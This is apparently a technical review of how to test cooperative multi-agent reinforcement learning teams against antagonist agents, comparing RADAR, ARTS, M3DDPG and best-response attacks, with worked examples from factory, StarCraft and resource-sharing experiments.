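| Antagonists trained | One in the test | Two in the test | Three in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| In pairs | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| In threes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The RADAR suite measures only the diagonal, from 0.80 through 0.55 to 0.30. The full table shows how much of this drop of 0.50 is due to the number. Let $\mu(a, b)$ be the score with $b$ antagonists that trained in groups of $a$. Then

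$$\mu(1,1) - \mu(3,3) = \underbrace{\mu(1,1) - \mu(1,3)}_{\text{number}} + \underbrace{\mu(1,3) - \mu(3,3)}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

In the example, the number of antagonists accounts for 0.20 and their behaviour for 0.30. This split depends on the order of the two steps. Changing the behaviour first, from $\mu(1,1)$ to $\mu(3,1)$, gives 0.10 for behaviour and 0.40 for number, because adding antagonists has a larger effect when they were trained in groups of three. The tester should therefore report the whole table instead of a single split.

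The crossed design needs no further training. Each set in the RADAR suite already contains one antagonist for every position in the team, so the tester can insert any number of them. With ten sets per training ratio and 50 episodes per test, a complete pass takes 4,500 episodes instead of 1,500. If that is too many to run throughout training, the tester can run the full table once at the end.

Some combinations put antagonists in situations they never met in training. Three agents that each learned to block the entry alone might all head for the same spot and get in one another's way. If they did little harm, that would reflect their poor coordination as well as the team's resilience. This would be less of a problem with antagonists trained at varying ratios. It would also be less of a problem with simple programmed failures, since an agent that stops moving behaves the same way whether or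 not others stop too.

The table should also include replacements that do not work against the team. Replacing a teammate with an antagonist both removes a helper and adds an opponent. Peng and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on cooperative teams for not showing which of these changes caused the failures. In their own experiments, making just one team member act at random could severely increase the failure rate. To separate the two effects, the tester can remove an agent and compare the result with that of putting an antagonist in the same position. In the factory, making the agent idle would be a poor substitute for removing it, because an idle agent can block a belt.

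### Whether more antagonists make a harder test

A higher antagonist ratio does not always make a test harder, even in the results of the ARTS paper, which treats the ratio as the test's difficulty. In the eight-agent factory, DQN protagonists trained at a ratio of 0.75 completed more than 60% of their tasks against four or six antagonists, but did rather poorly against two. A likely reason is that they had always trained as a pair among six antagonists, so they had never learned to share the belts among six protagonists, as they had to when there were only two antagonists.

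The ranking of antagonists trained by different methods also reverses with team size. In the eight-agent factory, six DQN antagonists kept protagonists from finishing 71% of the time, averaged over several kinds of team. Seven antagonists trained with QMixMax, a method designed for teams with a single protagonist, did so less often. In the four-agent factory, with three antagonists of either kind, the QMixMax antagonists were the strongest of all.

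Peng and colleagues found support for the assumption in three StarCraft scenarios, where several attackers did more harm than one, though the advantage of larger numbers held only "to some extent". Their attackers were added to the game and did not replace team members, so the results do not include the effect of losing a teammate. But Peng and colleagues trained new attackers for each number, so the results again mix the effect of number with that of behaviour.

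The same problem makes it hard to interpret a test of the defence PATROL by Peng and colleagues. In a duel between single soldiers, a soldier trained with PATROL won 82% of its games under attack. After the researchers changed the density of attackers and retrained them, it won 38%. This shows that the soldier was not safe from attackers in general, but not whether it would have withstood a different number of the original ones.

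The harm can also level off as more agents are replaced. Once one antagonist blocks the factory's entry, a second in the same place adds little. In some experiments from 2026, a lone defector did more damage than a group. Testing only the highest ratio to save time may therefore miss the worst case. It is safer to test every number of replacements in a small team and a range of numbers, including one, in a large team.

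When too many agents are replaced, the task may become impossible. In the predator-prey game, a lone protagonist, however well trained, captures nothing if the three antagonists stay out of its sight. Such a test can't show differences between methods. It also makes the worst-case score less useful, because a single impossible case can reduce every method's score to the same value.

Whether a task is impossible for one protagonist depends partly on the antagonists. In the four-agent ARTS factory, single protagonists trained with QMIX did well against three antagonists. Those trained with QMixMax, also against three, learned slightly faster in the first 1,000 episodes but became much worse after 3,000. Phan and colleagues attribute a similar decline in RADAR's single-protagonist variant to the antagonists eventually learning to stall the protagonist.

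A reference team can help identify impossible cases. The tester trains it directly against the frozen antagonists of one test case, at the same ratio, and records how much of the task it completes. If even this team completes almost nothing, the case is probably too hard to distinguish between methods. The team may also have failed because its learning method was weak, so trying more than one method is worthwhile. The tester should decide which cases to leave out of the ranking before seeing the results of the compared methods, because a later choice could favour one of them.

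Replacing the same share of agents can make the task impossible for one team and manageable for another. When three quarters are replaced, a team of four has one protagonist left, a team of eight has two, and a team of 16 has four. A lone predator has no partner to hunt with, so the smallest team may score lower only because of the rules of the game.

### Agents, links and time steps

Some studies count attacked communication links instead of agents. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that exchange what they have learned over a network during training. In distributed computing, "Byzantine" faults can take any form, including deliberate deception. Lee and Panagou assume that all agents cooperate and that only messages between them can be altered or lost, whereas much of the earlier work assumed that some agents were Byzantine.

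At each time step, every agent first sends a message to its neighbours and then forwards the messages it has received. An agent thus gets copies of the same message by different routes and can compare them. The attacker may corrupt at most $F$ links per time step, counted over both rounds:

$$|E_B^1(t)| + |E_B^2(t)| \le F$$

Here $E_B^1(t)$ and $E_B^2(t)$ are the sets of links attacked in the first and second rounds. The limit applies to each step separately, so the attacker can choose different links at each step. A link in the second round counts once even if the attacker alters several messages forwarded over it.

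Lee and Panagou prove that the agents almost surely learn what they would have learned without an attack, provided the network has enough redundant routes and the learned estimates have a simple linear form. Earlier methods guaranteed only that the agents would get close to this result. But those methods had to cope with Byzantine agents, a harder problem. Lee and Panagou point out that learning the optimal policies is generally impossible with such agents.

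Showing that a method tolerates three attacked links does not show that it tolerates three antagonists. An agent with five neighbours sends over five links in each round, so one lying agent can do as much damage to communication as ten attacked links. The agent can also block a belt, which no attack on messages can do directly. In the RADAR factory, the agents exchange no messages during the test, so there are no links to count.

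Disturbed time steps offer another measure. In the RADAR tests, an antagonist stays in the team for the whole episode, up to 50 steps. A real agent might fail for ten steps and then resume work. If $n_t$ is the number of antagonists at step $t$, the total disturbance is

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. One antagonist for 20 steps and two for 10 steps both give $B = 20$. They may still do different amounts of harm, and so may the same failure at different times. Blocking the factory's entry for the first 20 steps delays most of the team, whereas blocking it for the last 20 may affect nobody. A test with temporary failures should therefore fix the number of failed agents, the start and the duration, and use the same values for every method.

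These counts can't be used to rank different kinds of disturbance by difficulty, because Li and colleagues found in their noise tests that disturbing one agent in one way can be worse than disturbing all of them in another.

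## How the antagonists behave and who trains them

Two antagonists can do very different amounts of harm even if they take the same place in the team for the same length of time. In the factory, an agent that wanders may delay the others by a few steps, while one that has learned to block the entry can stop most of the work. The tester must therefore decide how the antagonists choose their actions and, if they learn, which algorithm trains them.

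### Four kinds of antagonist

The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest, as a tester would normally expect them to rank:

| Antagonist | How it picks actions | Failure it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Does nothing | A crashed program or an empty battery |
| Random | Draws its actions by chance | A corrupted controller |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the lowest estimated value for the team | A fault that does the most damage possible at each moment |
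| Learned zero-sum | Follows a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | A deliberate attacker |

A perfect zero-sum antagonist does at least as much harm as any other antagonist that observes no more than it does, because it could always copy the other's behaviour. Training only approximates a perfect antagonist, so a trained one may do less harm than some others. If it does less harm than an idle one, its training went wrong.

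Inactive and random antagonists are therefore useful as a baseline even when the tester cares mostly about attacks. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used them this way in two-player games between simulated robots. In a penalty shoot-out, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of the games, presumably because the kicker sometimes misses without the goalkeeper doing anything. In sumo wrestling and in a game where one robot must run past another, they won less than 1%. Winning half the games is therefore strong evidence that a trained blocker's attack works, but very weak evidence for a trained goalkeeper's.

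A test must specify when an inactive antagonist stops moving. All factory agents start at the entry and must be able to share that position, so an antagonist that never moves probably obstructs nobody, while one that stops after ten steps may be standing on a belt. For a random antagonist, the test must specify how often it draws a new action. An antagonist that draws a new direction at every step mostly jitters around one spot, but one that keeps each direction for several steps crosses the factory and meets more of the team.

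#### Greedy antagonists

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose at every step both the agents to attack and the worst actions for them:

$$(\mathcal{M}, a^{\mathcal{M}}) = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M},\, a^{\mathcal{M}}} Q(s, a^{\mathcal{M}}, a^{-\mathcal{M}})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of attacked agents, $a^{\mathcal{M}}$ their actions and $a^{-\mathcal{M}}$ those of the other agents. $Q$ estimates the team's future reward from state $s$. With four attacked agents out of 16 and six actions each, there are about 2.4 million combinations of agents and actions per step, so Zhou and Liu search with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps 400 candidates. They then distort what the chosen agents observe until those agents pick the bad actions. An antagonist that replaces an agent can skip this stage and take the bad action directly.

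The value estimates from the team's own training are unsuitable for $Q$, because methods such as QMIX learn them assuming that every agent acts optimally. Zhou and Liu train a separate estimate by running the trained team with occasional random actions. That estimate assumes that the team acts mostly as normal after the current step. In the factory, it would rate a blocked entry as a delay of about one step, since the agent should move on at the next. A greedy antagonist may therefore miss sabotage that only works when it continues for a long time.

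This kind of antagonist is hard to include in a frozen test suite because its actions depend on a value estimate for one team. Each team being compared therefore needs its own estimate, trained for the same number of steps.

#### Learned antagonists

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a "traitor" agent in StarCraft II teams that had already learned to play. They froze the other agents and rewarded the traitor when its teammates suffered damage or died. The four QMIX and MAPPO teams in two scenarios won 97% to 100% of their games without a traitor. After the traitor was trained, three won no games, and the fourth, a QMIX team of eleven Marines, won 6%.

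The traitor hid behind its teammates while they fought, then walked forward and died once they were dead. This looks much like the behavior of an inactive agent, but Guo and colleagues argue that the traitor's actions disrupted its teammates' decisions. As partial support, they point out that ten Marines controlled by learned policies can beat eleven almost every time, so a team can win with one fighter missing. However, those ten had trained as a team of ten, while the traitor's teammates were used to fighting as a team of eleven. Replacing the traitor with an idle agent would have shown how much of the damage came from what the traitor learned.

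The results also show why an overwhelming antagonist does little to help rank methods. Guo and colleagues take the 6% win rate as a sign that QMIX is more robust than MAPPO, but that is two wins in 32 games. In the same scenario, the MAPPO team killed more enemies on average, 6.3 compared with 4.8.

### Equal conditions for the antagonists

A learned antagonist has several settings that affect its strength. If they differ between the tests of two methods, so may the scores.

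Tests differ in what the antagonist observes. The traitor in StarCraft saw only what an ordinary team member sees. In ARTS, Phan and colleagues let antagonists distinguish protagonists from other antagonists. Zhou and Liu's value estimate uses the full state of the environment. Each option represents a different attacker, and a tester can justify any of them as long as every method faces the same one.

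The number of environment steps used to train an adversary also matters, including those spent searching for good settings. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, after manual tuning and a random search over 100 configurations. If a tester tuned an adversary against one method's team and reused the settings against the others, the first method would face the best-tuned attack.

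The antagonist may also control only some of an agent's actions. If the agent's own policy is $\pi_i$ and the antagonist's is $\nu_i$, the mixture is

$$\pi_i^{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_i + \alpha\,\nu_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of steps that the antagonist controls on average. In the RADAR tests and in the traitor experiments, $\alpha$ is 1. A lower value could represent a controller that fails intermittently. The share of changed actions can be smaller than $\alpha$, because a random antagonist with six actions picks the agent's intended action one time in six. At $\alpha = 0.3$, it changes about 25% of the actions.

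Two antagonists with equal shares still give unequal tests if only one of them chooses when to act. A fault at a crowded hub, for example, will probably do more harm than the same fault on an empty belt. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one component to decide when a fault occurs and which agent it hits, and another to make that agent act randomly or as harmfully as possible. The paper uses this scheme for training, but a test could time its faults in the same way.

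Finally, the antagonist's reward should match the score the tester reports. The factory antagonists lower the team's reward, but the score counts only finished task lists. With the 2020 penalty of 0.1 points per step, delaying one protagonist's completion by ten steps reduces the team's reward as much as one unfinished task does. With the later penalty of 0.01, the same delay reduces it by a tenth as much. The 2020 antagonists therefore had a stronger incentive to cause delays, which do not affect the completion rate if the protagonist still finishes in time.

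### Measuring the antagonists

A team that does well against weak antagonists may not be resilient, so the tester needs to know how good the antagonists are. Phan and colleagues measure this with the flaw probability, which is the share of protagonists that fail to finish:

$$P_{\text{flaw}} = 1 - R_{\text{complete}}$$

where $R_{\text{complete}}$ is the average protagonist completion rate. They tested each set of antagonists against six kinds of protagonist and averaged the results. The protagonists came from DQN and QMIX, each with and without antagonists in training, and from two methods called Minimax and QMixMax, which train a single protagonist against all the other agents.

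Minimax and QMixMax approximate Minimax-Q, in which an agent prepares for the worst that its opponents can do. With several antagonists, finding the worst joint action takes a lot of computation, because seven antagonists with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions. QMixMax trains its antagonists with QMIX, whose structure lets each antagonist pick its best action separately, which reduces the search to 42 values. Minimax trains its antagonists independently with DQN.

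| Antagonists | Four-agent factory | Eight-agent factory |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Lowest, at most 0.5 | Lowest, above 0.5 |
| DQN, trained at ratio 0.75 | Above 0.6 | 0.71, the highest |
| QMIX, trained at ratio 0.75 | At most 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
| Minimax | Above 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
| QMixMax | 0.67, the highest | Above 0.6 |

Trained antagonists found more flaws than random ones, but there were also fewer random ones. The trained kinds differ only modestly from each other. In the four-agent factory, DQN, Minimax and QMixMax all lie between 0.6 and 0.67.

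QMixMax produced protagonists that performed poorly in every test, but its antagonists were the strongest in the four-agent factory. A tester should therefore not judge an algorithm's antagonists by the quality of its protagonists. Phan and colleagues recommend QMixMax for finding flaws in settings that look easy.

#### What the flaw probability includes

The flaw probability depends on which protagonists are in the average, as well as on the antagonists. In the eight-agent factory, the protagonists that DQN had trained without antagonists never finished, whatever they faced. They add 1/6, or about 0.17, to every antagonist's score, which helps explain why even random antagonists exceeded 0.5 there. Without these protagonists, DQN antagonists would score about 0.65 instead of 0.71.

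Teams can also fail when every agent works as trained. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise existing tests for concentrating on attacks and overlooking these failures. They look for starting states in which agents predict different returns. If one agent predicts a return of 100 and its teammate predicts 20, at least one is wrong, since both receive the same reward. In most of the configurations they tested, selecting starting states by this disagreement exposed more failures than random or evolutionary search alone.

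If a starting state of this kind comes up in an antagonist test, the flaw probability attributes the failure to the antagonist. To correct for this, the tester can run the intact team from the same starting states and subtract its failures:

$$H = P_{\text{flaw}}(\text{with antagonists}) - P_{\text{flaw}}(\text{intact team})$$

If the protagonists never finish anything, both terms are 1 and $H$ is 0. The antagonists do no measurable harm because the protagonists have no performance to reduce.

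The antagonist with the highest flaw probability is not necessarily the most useful. Suppose one antagonist stops 90% of the protagonists in every team, and another stops 30% in one team and 70% in another. The first has the higher flaw probability, but only the second reveals a difference between the teams. A test suite needs antagonists of both moderate and high strength.

### Test antagonists from a competitor's algorithm

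Phan and colleagues trained the suite's antagonists with versions of RADAR, which also produced the antagonists that RADAR's protagonists trained against. Those protagonists may therefore have faced similar tactics in training, which could explain part of RADAR's lead in worst-case performance.

The comparison with COMA, QMIX and IAC cannot show whether RADAR benefited from training with antagonists similar to those in the tests. None of the three had met any antagonist in training, whereas RADAR had practised both with antagonists in general and with this kind in particular. The tests between variants of RADAR are more informative. One variant trained at a fixed ratio of 1/2, exactly like the suite's antagonists for that ratio. If similarity to the test agents were decisive, this variant should have come first at a test ratio of 1/2, but ordinary RADAR, which trains at varying ratios, matched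 or beat it.

Another variant, RAT, also trains protagonists and antagonists in turns, but with IAC. In the 16-agent factory, RAT did better against the suite's antagonists than RADAR did when trained without antagonists. RAT's protagonists had practised against IAC antagonists, so at least some of the benefit of practice carried over to antagonists trained with a different algorithm. In the four-agent factory, RADAR did better than RAT even when trained without antagonists. There, how RADAR assigns credit seems to have mattered more than practice.

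The ARTS experiments support the same conclusion. Protagonists trained with DQN or QMIX at a ratio of 0.75 were highly resilient to antagonists trained with DQN, QMIX, Minimax and QMixMax. However, all four algorithms use forms of Q-learning, so their antagonists may be more similar to each other than to antagonists trained with a policy-gradient method.

The shared origin is therefore unlikely to explain all of RADAR's lead, but it could have made the lead larger. A shared origin doesn't guarantee a lead, because COMA, QMIX and IAC did about as well as RADAR in the small predator-prey game, where the test antagonists also came from RADAR variants.

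#### Antagonists from several families

Phan and colleagues say that any algorithm can train the test agents, and they name M3DDPG and ARTS as alternatives. A suite could take equal shares of its antagonists from value decomposition, independent learners and policy-gradient methods with a central critic. With four sets of antagonists for each family of algorithms and each antagonist ratio, it would need 36 training runs, compared with 30 for the RADAR suite.

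The tester can then measure how much a method gains from antagonists of its own family. Suppose RADAR and RAT both face antagonists from RADAR and from IAC, with these invented completion rates:

| Protagonists | Against RADAR antagonists | Against IAC antagonists |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RAT | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| RADAR's lead | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The two leads differ by 0.13, which is the effect of matching protagonists with antagonists of their own family. If one family is stronger overall, this difference does not change as long as that family lowers both methods' scores by the same amount. RADAR is ahead in both columns, but a tester who used only RADAR antagonists would greatly overestimate its lead.

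It is safer to publish the whole table, or to choose families that none of the compared methods uses. Removing each method's own family from its score would be a poor solution, because the methods would again face different opponents.

### Why a fixed suite misses the worst case

However varied the suite, it contains only a small selection of possible antagonists. Let $s(\pi, a)$ be the expected completion rate of team $\pi$ when antagonist $a$ joins it, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of antagonists in the suite, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all antagonists that could join. Then

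$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{S}} s(\pi, a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(\pi, a)$$

because every antagonist in $\mathcal{S}$ is also in $\mathcal{A}$. The lowest expected score in the suite can equal the true worst case or overstate it, but never understate it. Measured scores are less tidy, since the lowest of several noisy averages tends to come out too low.

An overstatement would do little damage to a comparison if it were the same for every team. The following example shows what happens when it is not:

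| Antagonist | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| First, in the suite | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second, in the suite | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Third, not in the suite | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lowest in the suite | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lowest of all three | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Team A leads by 0.1 on the suite, but team B leads by 0.3 when the third antagonist is included. The suite overstates A's worst-case performance by 0.5 and B's by only 0.1. The order flips whenever the leader's overstatement exceeds the other team's by more than the apparent lead, and here the difference is 0.4.

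Whether the flip matters depends on the cause of the failures. If the third antagonist represents a rare breakdown, an operator might still prefer team A. If the failures come from an attacker who can study the team before acting, the attacker will choose the third antagonist every time.

### Attacks fitted to one team

In a best-response attack, the tester searches for the third antagonist directly by freezing the finished team and training a new antagonist against it. The frozen agents are part of the new antagonist's environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it.

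Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that had learned through self-play over 680 million to 1,360 million steps. The attackers trained for less than 3% as long and could observe only the targets' actions, not their networks. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, a blocker trained this way won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It never stood up, and instead lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner's policy choose bad actions.

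The researchers confirmed this explanation by hiding the blocker's position from the runner:

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Trained blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | At most 1% |

The runner with full sight would rank first against ordinary opponents, but it ranks below the other runner against the trained blocker. This is a measured case of the flip between teams A and B. The comparison is unfair to the runner with full sight, though, because the blocker had trained against that runner and no blocker had trained against the other. A shared test suite becomes biased against a method in the same way if a tester adds an attack fitted only to that method.

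Fitted attacks also expose defences that work only against a known opponent. Gleave and colleagues protected a target from its attacker by training it further against that attacker. When they ran the attack procedure again, it produced a new attacker that won by physically getting in the target's way. A test suite with only the first attacker would have made the problem look solved.

The weakness of the approach is that its result depends on how well the attack learns. In sumo, where an attacker that falls over loses at once, the attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. This worked very well against one target, but against two others the attackers won only 62% and 45% of their matches, less than ordinary opponents did. A comparison based only on fitted attacks would therefore have overrated these two targets.

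### *Learning to Contest*

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) is a more recent example with cooperative teams. Its experiments are about sharing a resource fairly, and they test each policy with a defector, an agent that pursues its own gain. A defector is not quite an antagonist, since it harms the others only as a side effect, but testing with one involves the same problem of finding the worst case.

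Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step there is one unit of a resource, and every agent either claims it or yields. If $m$ agents claim, each of them receives

$$g(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & m = 1 \\ (1-c)/m & m \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the share lost through conflict. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far. At $c = 0.5$, a lone defector that claims takes the whole unit. If a second agent also claims, each gets 0.25. Cooperators can therefore hold back a defector by contesting its claims, but they waste part of the resource in doing so.

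Savcı measures the damage with the free-ride factor, the defectors' share of the resource divided by their fair share:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{def}} / U_{\text{all}}}{n_{\text{def}} / N}$$

Here $U_{\text{def}}$ is the total amount the defectors have received, $U_{\text{all}}$ the total for all agents, $n_{\text{def}}$ the number of defectors and $N$ the number of agents. A value of 1 is fair. In a team of six, a lone defector that takes everything scores 6.

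The proposed method, CAN, trains the cooperators against a growing collection of past defectors. To test each method, its trained cooperators stay fixed while a new defector trains against them for 1,500 updates. Teams trained with GGF, an existing method for fair sharing, let the defector take everything ($\rho = 6$). SOTO, another such method, held $\rho$ at 1 by making all agents claim all the time, which at $c = 0.9$ destroyed 90% of the resource. CAN kept $\rho$ between 1.2 and 1.5 and wasted almost nothing when no defector was present.

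#### A script that beat the trained defector

A second test added a very simple defector that always claims, whatever the others do. Savcı then reported the worse of the two results:

| Free-ride factor for CAN | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained defector | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Worse of trained and scripted | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

The rows come from separate training runs, which explains why the second is slightly lower at $c = 0.3$. At $c = 0.9$, the script took about 66% of the resource, almost four times its fair share. The trained defector had not found the script's strategy. CAN's cooperators contested the defector's claims, so it learned to claim only near the end of the episode, when there was little time left to punish it.

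Adding the script reversed one conclusion. With the trained defector alone, CAN looked safest at the highest level of waste, but with the script included it was most vulnerable there. The trained defector, though called a best response, was therefore not one. A team can appear resilient because attacks on it are hard to learn, even though a successful attack exists.

Savcı also gave the rival objectives the same 13,200 updates of training against defectors. At $c = 0.9$, with both defectors in the test, the rivals scored between 4.07 and 4.76. CAN's 3.93 was still the lowest, but by a much smaller margin than with the trained defector alone.

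#### The lone defector

In a further test, Savcı trained CAN with up to four defectors and then attacked it with groups of one, two and three:

| Number of defectors | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.9$ | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 6 |
| Two | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 3 |
| Three | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

The lone defector always has the highest factor. Savcı attributes this to larger groups of defectors having fewer cooperators to exploit. But the highest possible factor also falls as the group grows, so part of the pattern comes from the measure. Dividing the excess over 1 by its largest possible size corrects for this. At $c = 0.9$, the lone defector still ranks higher, with 12% of the possible excess against 2.5% for the pair. At $c = 0.3$, the order reverses, with 4% for one defector, 5.5% for two and 7% for three.

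These results come only from trained defectors. A scripted defector did more damage than a trained one elsewhere, so a group of scripted defectors might also do more damage than the table shows.

A lone defector is harder to deal with in a larger team. When Savcı applied the six-agent policy to a team of 24, one defector reached a factor of 8.8 at $c = 0.9$. In a large team, a single defector accounts for only a small part of what each cooperator observes, so the cooperators respond late. With one defector for every six agents, however, the factor fell from 2.5 to 1.5 as the team grew from six agents to 48. A suite that tests only a constant antagonist ratio would have missed the large team's weakness to a lone defector.

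### Combining a shared suite with equal attacks

A fixed suite gives all methods the same opponents, costs less and can run throughout training. A fitted attack can find weaknesses that the suite misses. Both overstate the true worst case, so combining them and keeping the lower score brings the estimate closer to it:

$$w(\pi) = \min\left(\min_{a \in \mathcal{S}} s(\pi, a),\; \min_{k} s(\pi, a_k^{\pi})\right)$$

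Here $a_k^{\pi}$ is the antagonist from the $k$-th attack on team $\pi$. The suite should include simple scripts, such as blocking the entry, because Savcı's results show that training can miss them. Every team then faces the same number of attacks, with the same algorithms, training steps, observations, reward and antagonist ratio.

Repeating the attack matters because a single run can fail by chance. If each run finds a team's weak point with probability $p$, $k$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.3$, one run misses it 70% of the time, five runs all miss it 17% of the time, and ten runs all miss it 3% of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained each attack with five random seeds and kept the best attacker. Anyone who does this should test the chosen attacker again in new episodes, since its success may have been partly luck.

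The extra training can be moderate if the tester attacks only finished teams. A RADAR team trains for 40,000 episodes, so five attacks of 1,200 episodes, each 3% as long as the team's training, would add 15%. But the right length depends on the task. Savcı's attacks took about 11% as many updates as the league training of the cooperators and their opponents, and still missed the strongest strategy. If the team's score is still falling when an attack ends, all attacks on all teams should run longer.

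Equal budgets do not ensure equally strong attacks, as CAN's deterred defector shows. Running every finished attack against the other teams too can reduce the difference. If an antagonist trained against team A harms team B more than the antagonists trained against B did, B's antagonists were too weak, and B should receive the lower score. This exchange is fair only if every team has had antagonists trained against it.

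The suite score and the attack score should also appear separately. Team A from the earlier example would score 0.6 in the suite and 0.1 under attack, and team B would score 0.5 and 0.4. An operator who mainly fears breakdowns like those in the suite might choose A, while one who expects a capable attacker would choose B.

A team may score low under attack because no policy could do much better, rather than because of a flaw that better training could remove. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to games with opposing players because, in collaborative tasks, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. In the factory, no policy can get a protagonist past an antagonist that blocks the only way in. A reference team trained against the frozen attacker can show whether a better score was possible, as it does for impossible test cases. If the attacked team completes 10% of its tasks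 and the reference team only 15%, there was little room for improvement. If the reference team completes 60%, the attacked team could have done much better.

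## Methods trained for a single failure scenario

A team can overfit to the antagonists it trains with, just as an antagonist can overfit to one team. For example, a team of four trained only with three of its members as antagonists may do well when tested with three antagonists but badly with one. Most methods that use antagonists train on one failure scenario or a narrow range of them, so a test that uses the same scenario favours them.

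### How a team comes to fit its scenario

Suppose a factory agent has to get past another agent to reach its next machine. The short belt gets it there in time if the other agent gives way, but not if the other agent blocks it. A detour gets it there in time in 60% of cases, whatever the other agent does. If the other agent is hostile with probability $q$, the short belt succeeds with probability $1-q$, so it is the better choice as long as $q$ is below 0.4. In a team of four, the number of antagonists in training decides which route the agent learns:

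| Antagonists in training | Chance that another agent is hostile | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Short belt |
| One | 1/3 | Short belt |
| Two | 2/3 | Detour |
| Three | 1 | Detour |

An agent trained with three antagonists takes the detour. With cooperative teammates, it arrives in time in only 60% of cases, although 100% was possible. An agent trained without antagonists takes the short belt and never arrives in time if all the other agents are hostile. Each agent has learned the best route for the conditions it was trained in, so more of the same training would not help either of them.

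Phan and colleagues report that in the ARTS experiments, the antagonists approach protagonists to block their paths, and the protagonists respond by avoiding every other agent. This habit is sensible when three out of four agents are hostile, but it wastes time among agents that would have given way.

### Minimax-Q and M3DDPG

Littman's Minimax-Q, from 1994, prepares an agent for the worst that a single opponent can do. In each state $s$, agent $i$ chooses the policy

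$$\pi_i^* = \arg\max_{\pi_i} \min_{a_j} \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$$

where $a_i$ is its own action, $a_j$ the opponent's action and $Q_i$ the return that agent $i$ expects. In the belt example, the worst case is 0 for the short belt and 60% for the detour, so the agent takes the detour even if other agents almost never block it. This caution suits a two-player game with opposing goals, for which Littman designed the method, but is expensive in a team that mostly cooperates.

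Protagonists trained with Minimax and QMixMax, the two approximations in the ARTS paper, performed poorly in every test, even against antagonists. A likely cause is the learning rule, which assumes that antagonists will always choose the actions they currently consider most harmful. As the antagonists improve, all of a protagonist's actions may come to look almost equally bad, which would fit the decline of both methods after 3,000 episodes. The number of antagonists in training can't be the cause, because ordinary QMIX protagonists learned to cope with three of them in the four-agent factory.

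M3DDPG applies the same pessimism to a whole team. Each agent treats itself as the only productive one and all others as adversaries. Searching for the worst joint action would take too long, so M3DDPG approximates the critic by a linear function around the other agents' actual actions. The most harmful small change to agent $j$'s action then follows the slope of the critic downwards:

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - \varepsilon \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

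Here $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. The harmful actions exist only in the critic's calculations, so no antagonist acts in the environment during training. M3DDPG therefore prepares its agents for a team in which every other agent deviates slightly, while an antagonist test replaces some agents completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Li and colleagues describe this mismatch as a known weakness of M3DDPG, whose agents fail under a large disturbance to a single agent.

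The mismatch may not be the only reason M3DDPG came last in the RADAR experiments. Phan and colleagues suspect that its training signal was weak. If a task is too hard for one productive agent, a method that trains every agent as the only productive one may learn nothing useful.

### ARTS and the fixed ratio

ARTS puts real antagonists into the team and lets the tester choose their share. This is more flexible than assuming that all others are hostile, but the right share must be known in advance or found by tuning. In 2020, Phan and colleagues considered varying the share during training but postponed it because it would have made systematic evaluation much harder.

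Changing the number of protagonists between episodes was also technically difficult, because many methods with centralised training use a critic with a fixed number of inputs, one for each agent's action. ARTS keeps the ratio constant and fills in estimated actions for the agents that did not take part.

### How RADAR varies the ratio

RADAR maintains one protagonist network and one antagonist network for each position in the team. Its training loop runs as follows:

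1. At the start of a phase, the algorithm draws an antagonist ratio between 0 and 1.
2. For each of the phase's ten episodes, it randomly picks the positions that the antagonists take. Protagonists fill the others.
3. The mixed team plays the episode, and the algorithm stores the observations, actions and rewards.
4. After an odd-numbered phase, the protagonists that took part learn from the stored episodes. After an even-numbered phase, the antagonists that took part learn from them.
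5. The algorithm then draws a new ratio. In the experiments, it repeated the loop for 4,000 phases.

Phan and colleagues call this loop randomised adversarial training, or RAT. With IAC as the learning algorithm, it is the RAT variant in their comparison. RADAR uses VDN instead, whose sum of individual values works with any number of agents. Protagonists and antagonists need separate sums because their rewards are opposites, and a single sum over both sides would always have a target of zero. In an episode with the protagonists $D_{\text{pro}}$ and the antagonists $D_{\text{ant}}$, the two sums learn to predict

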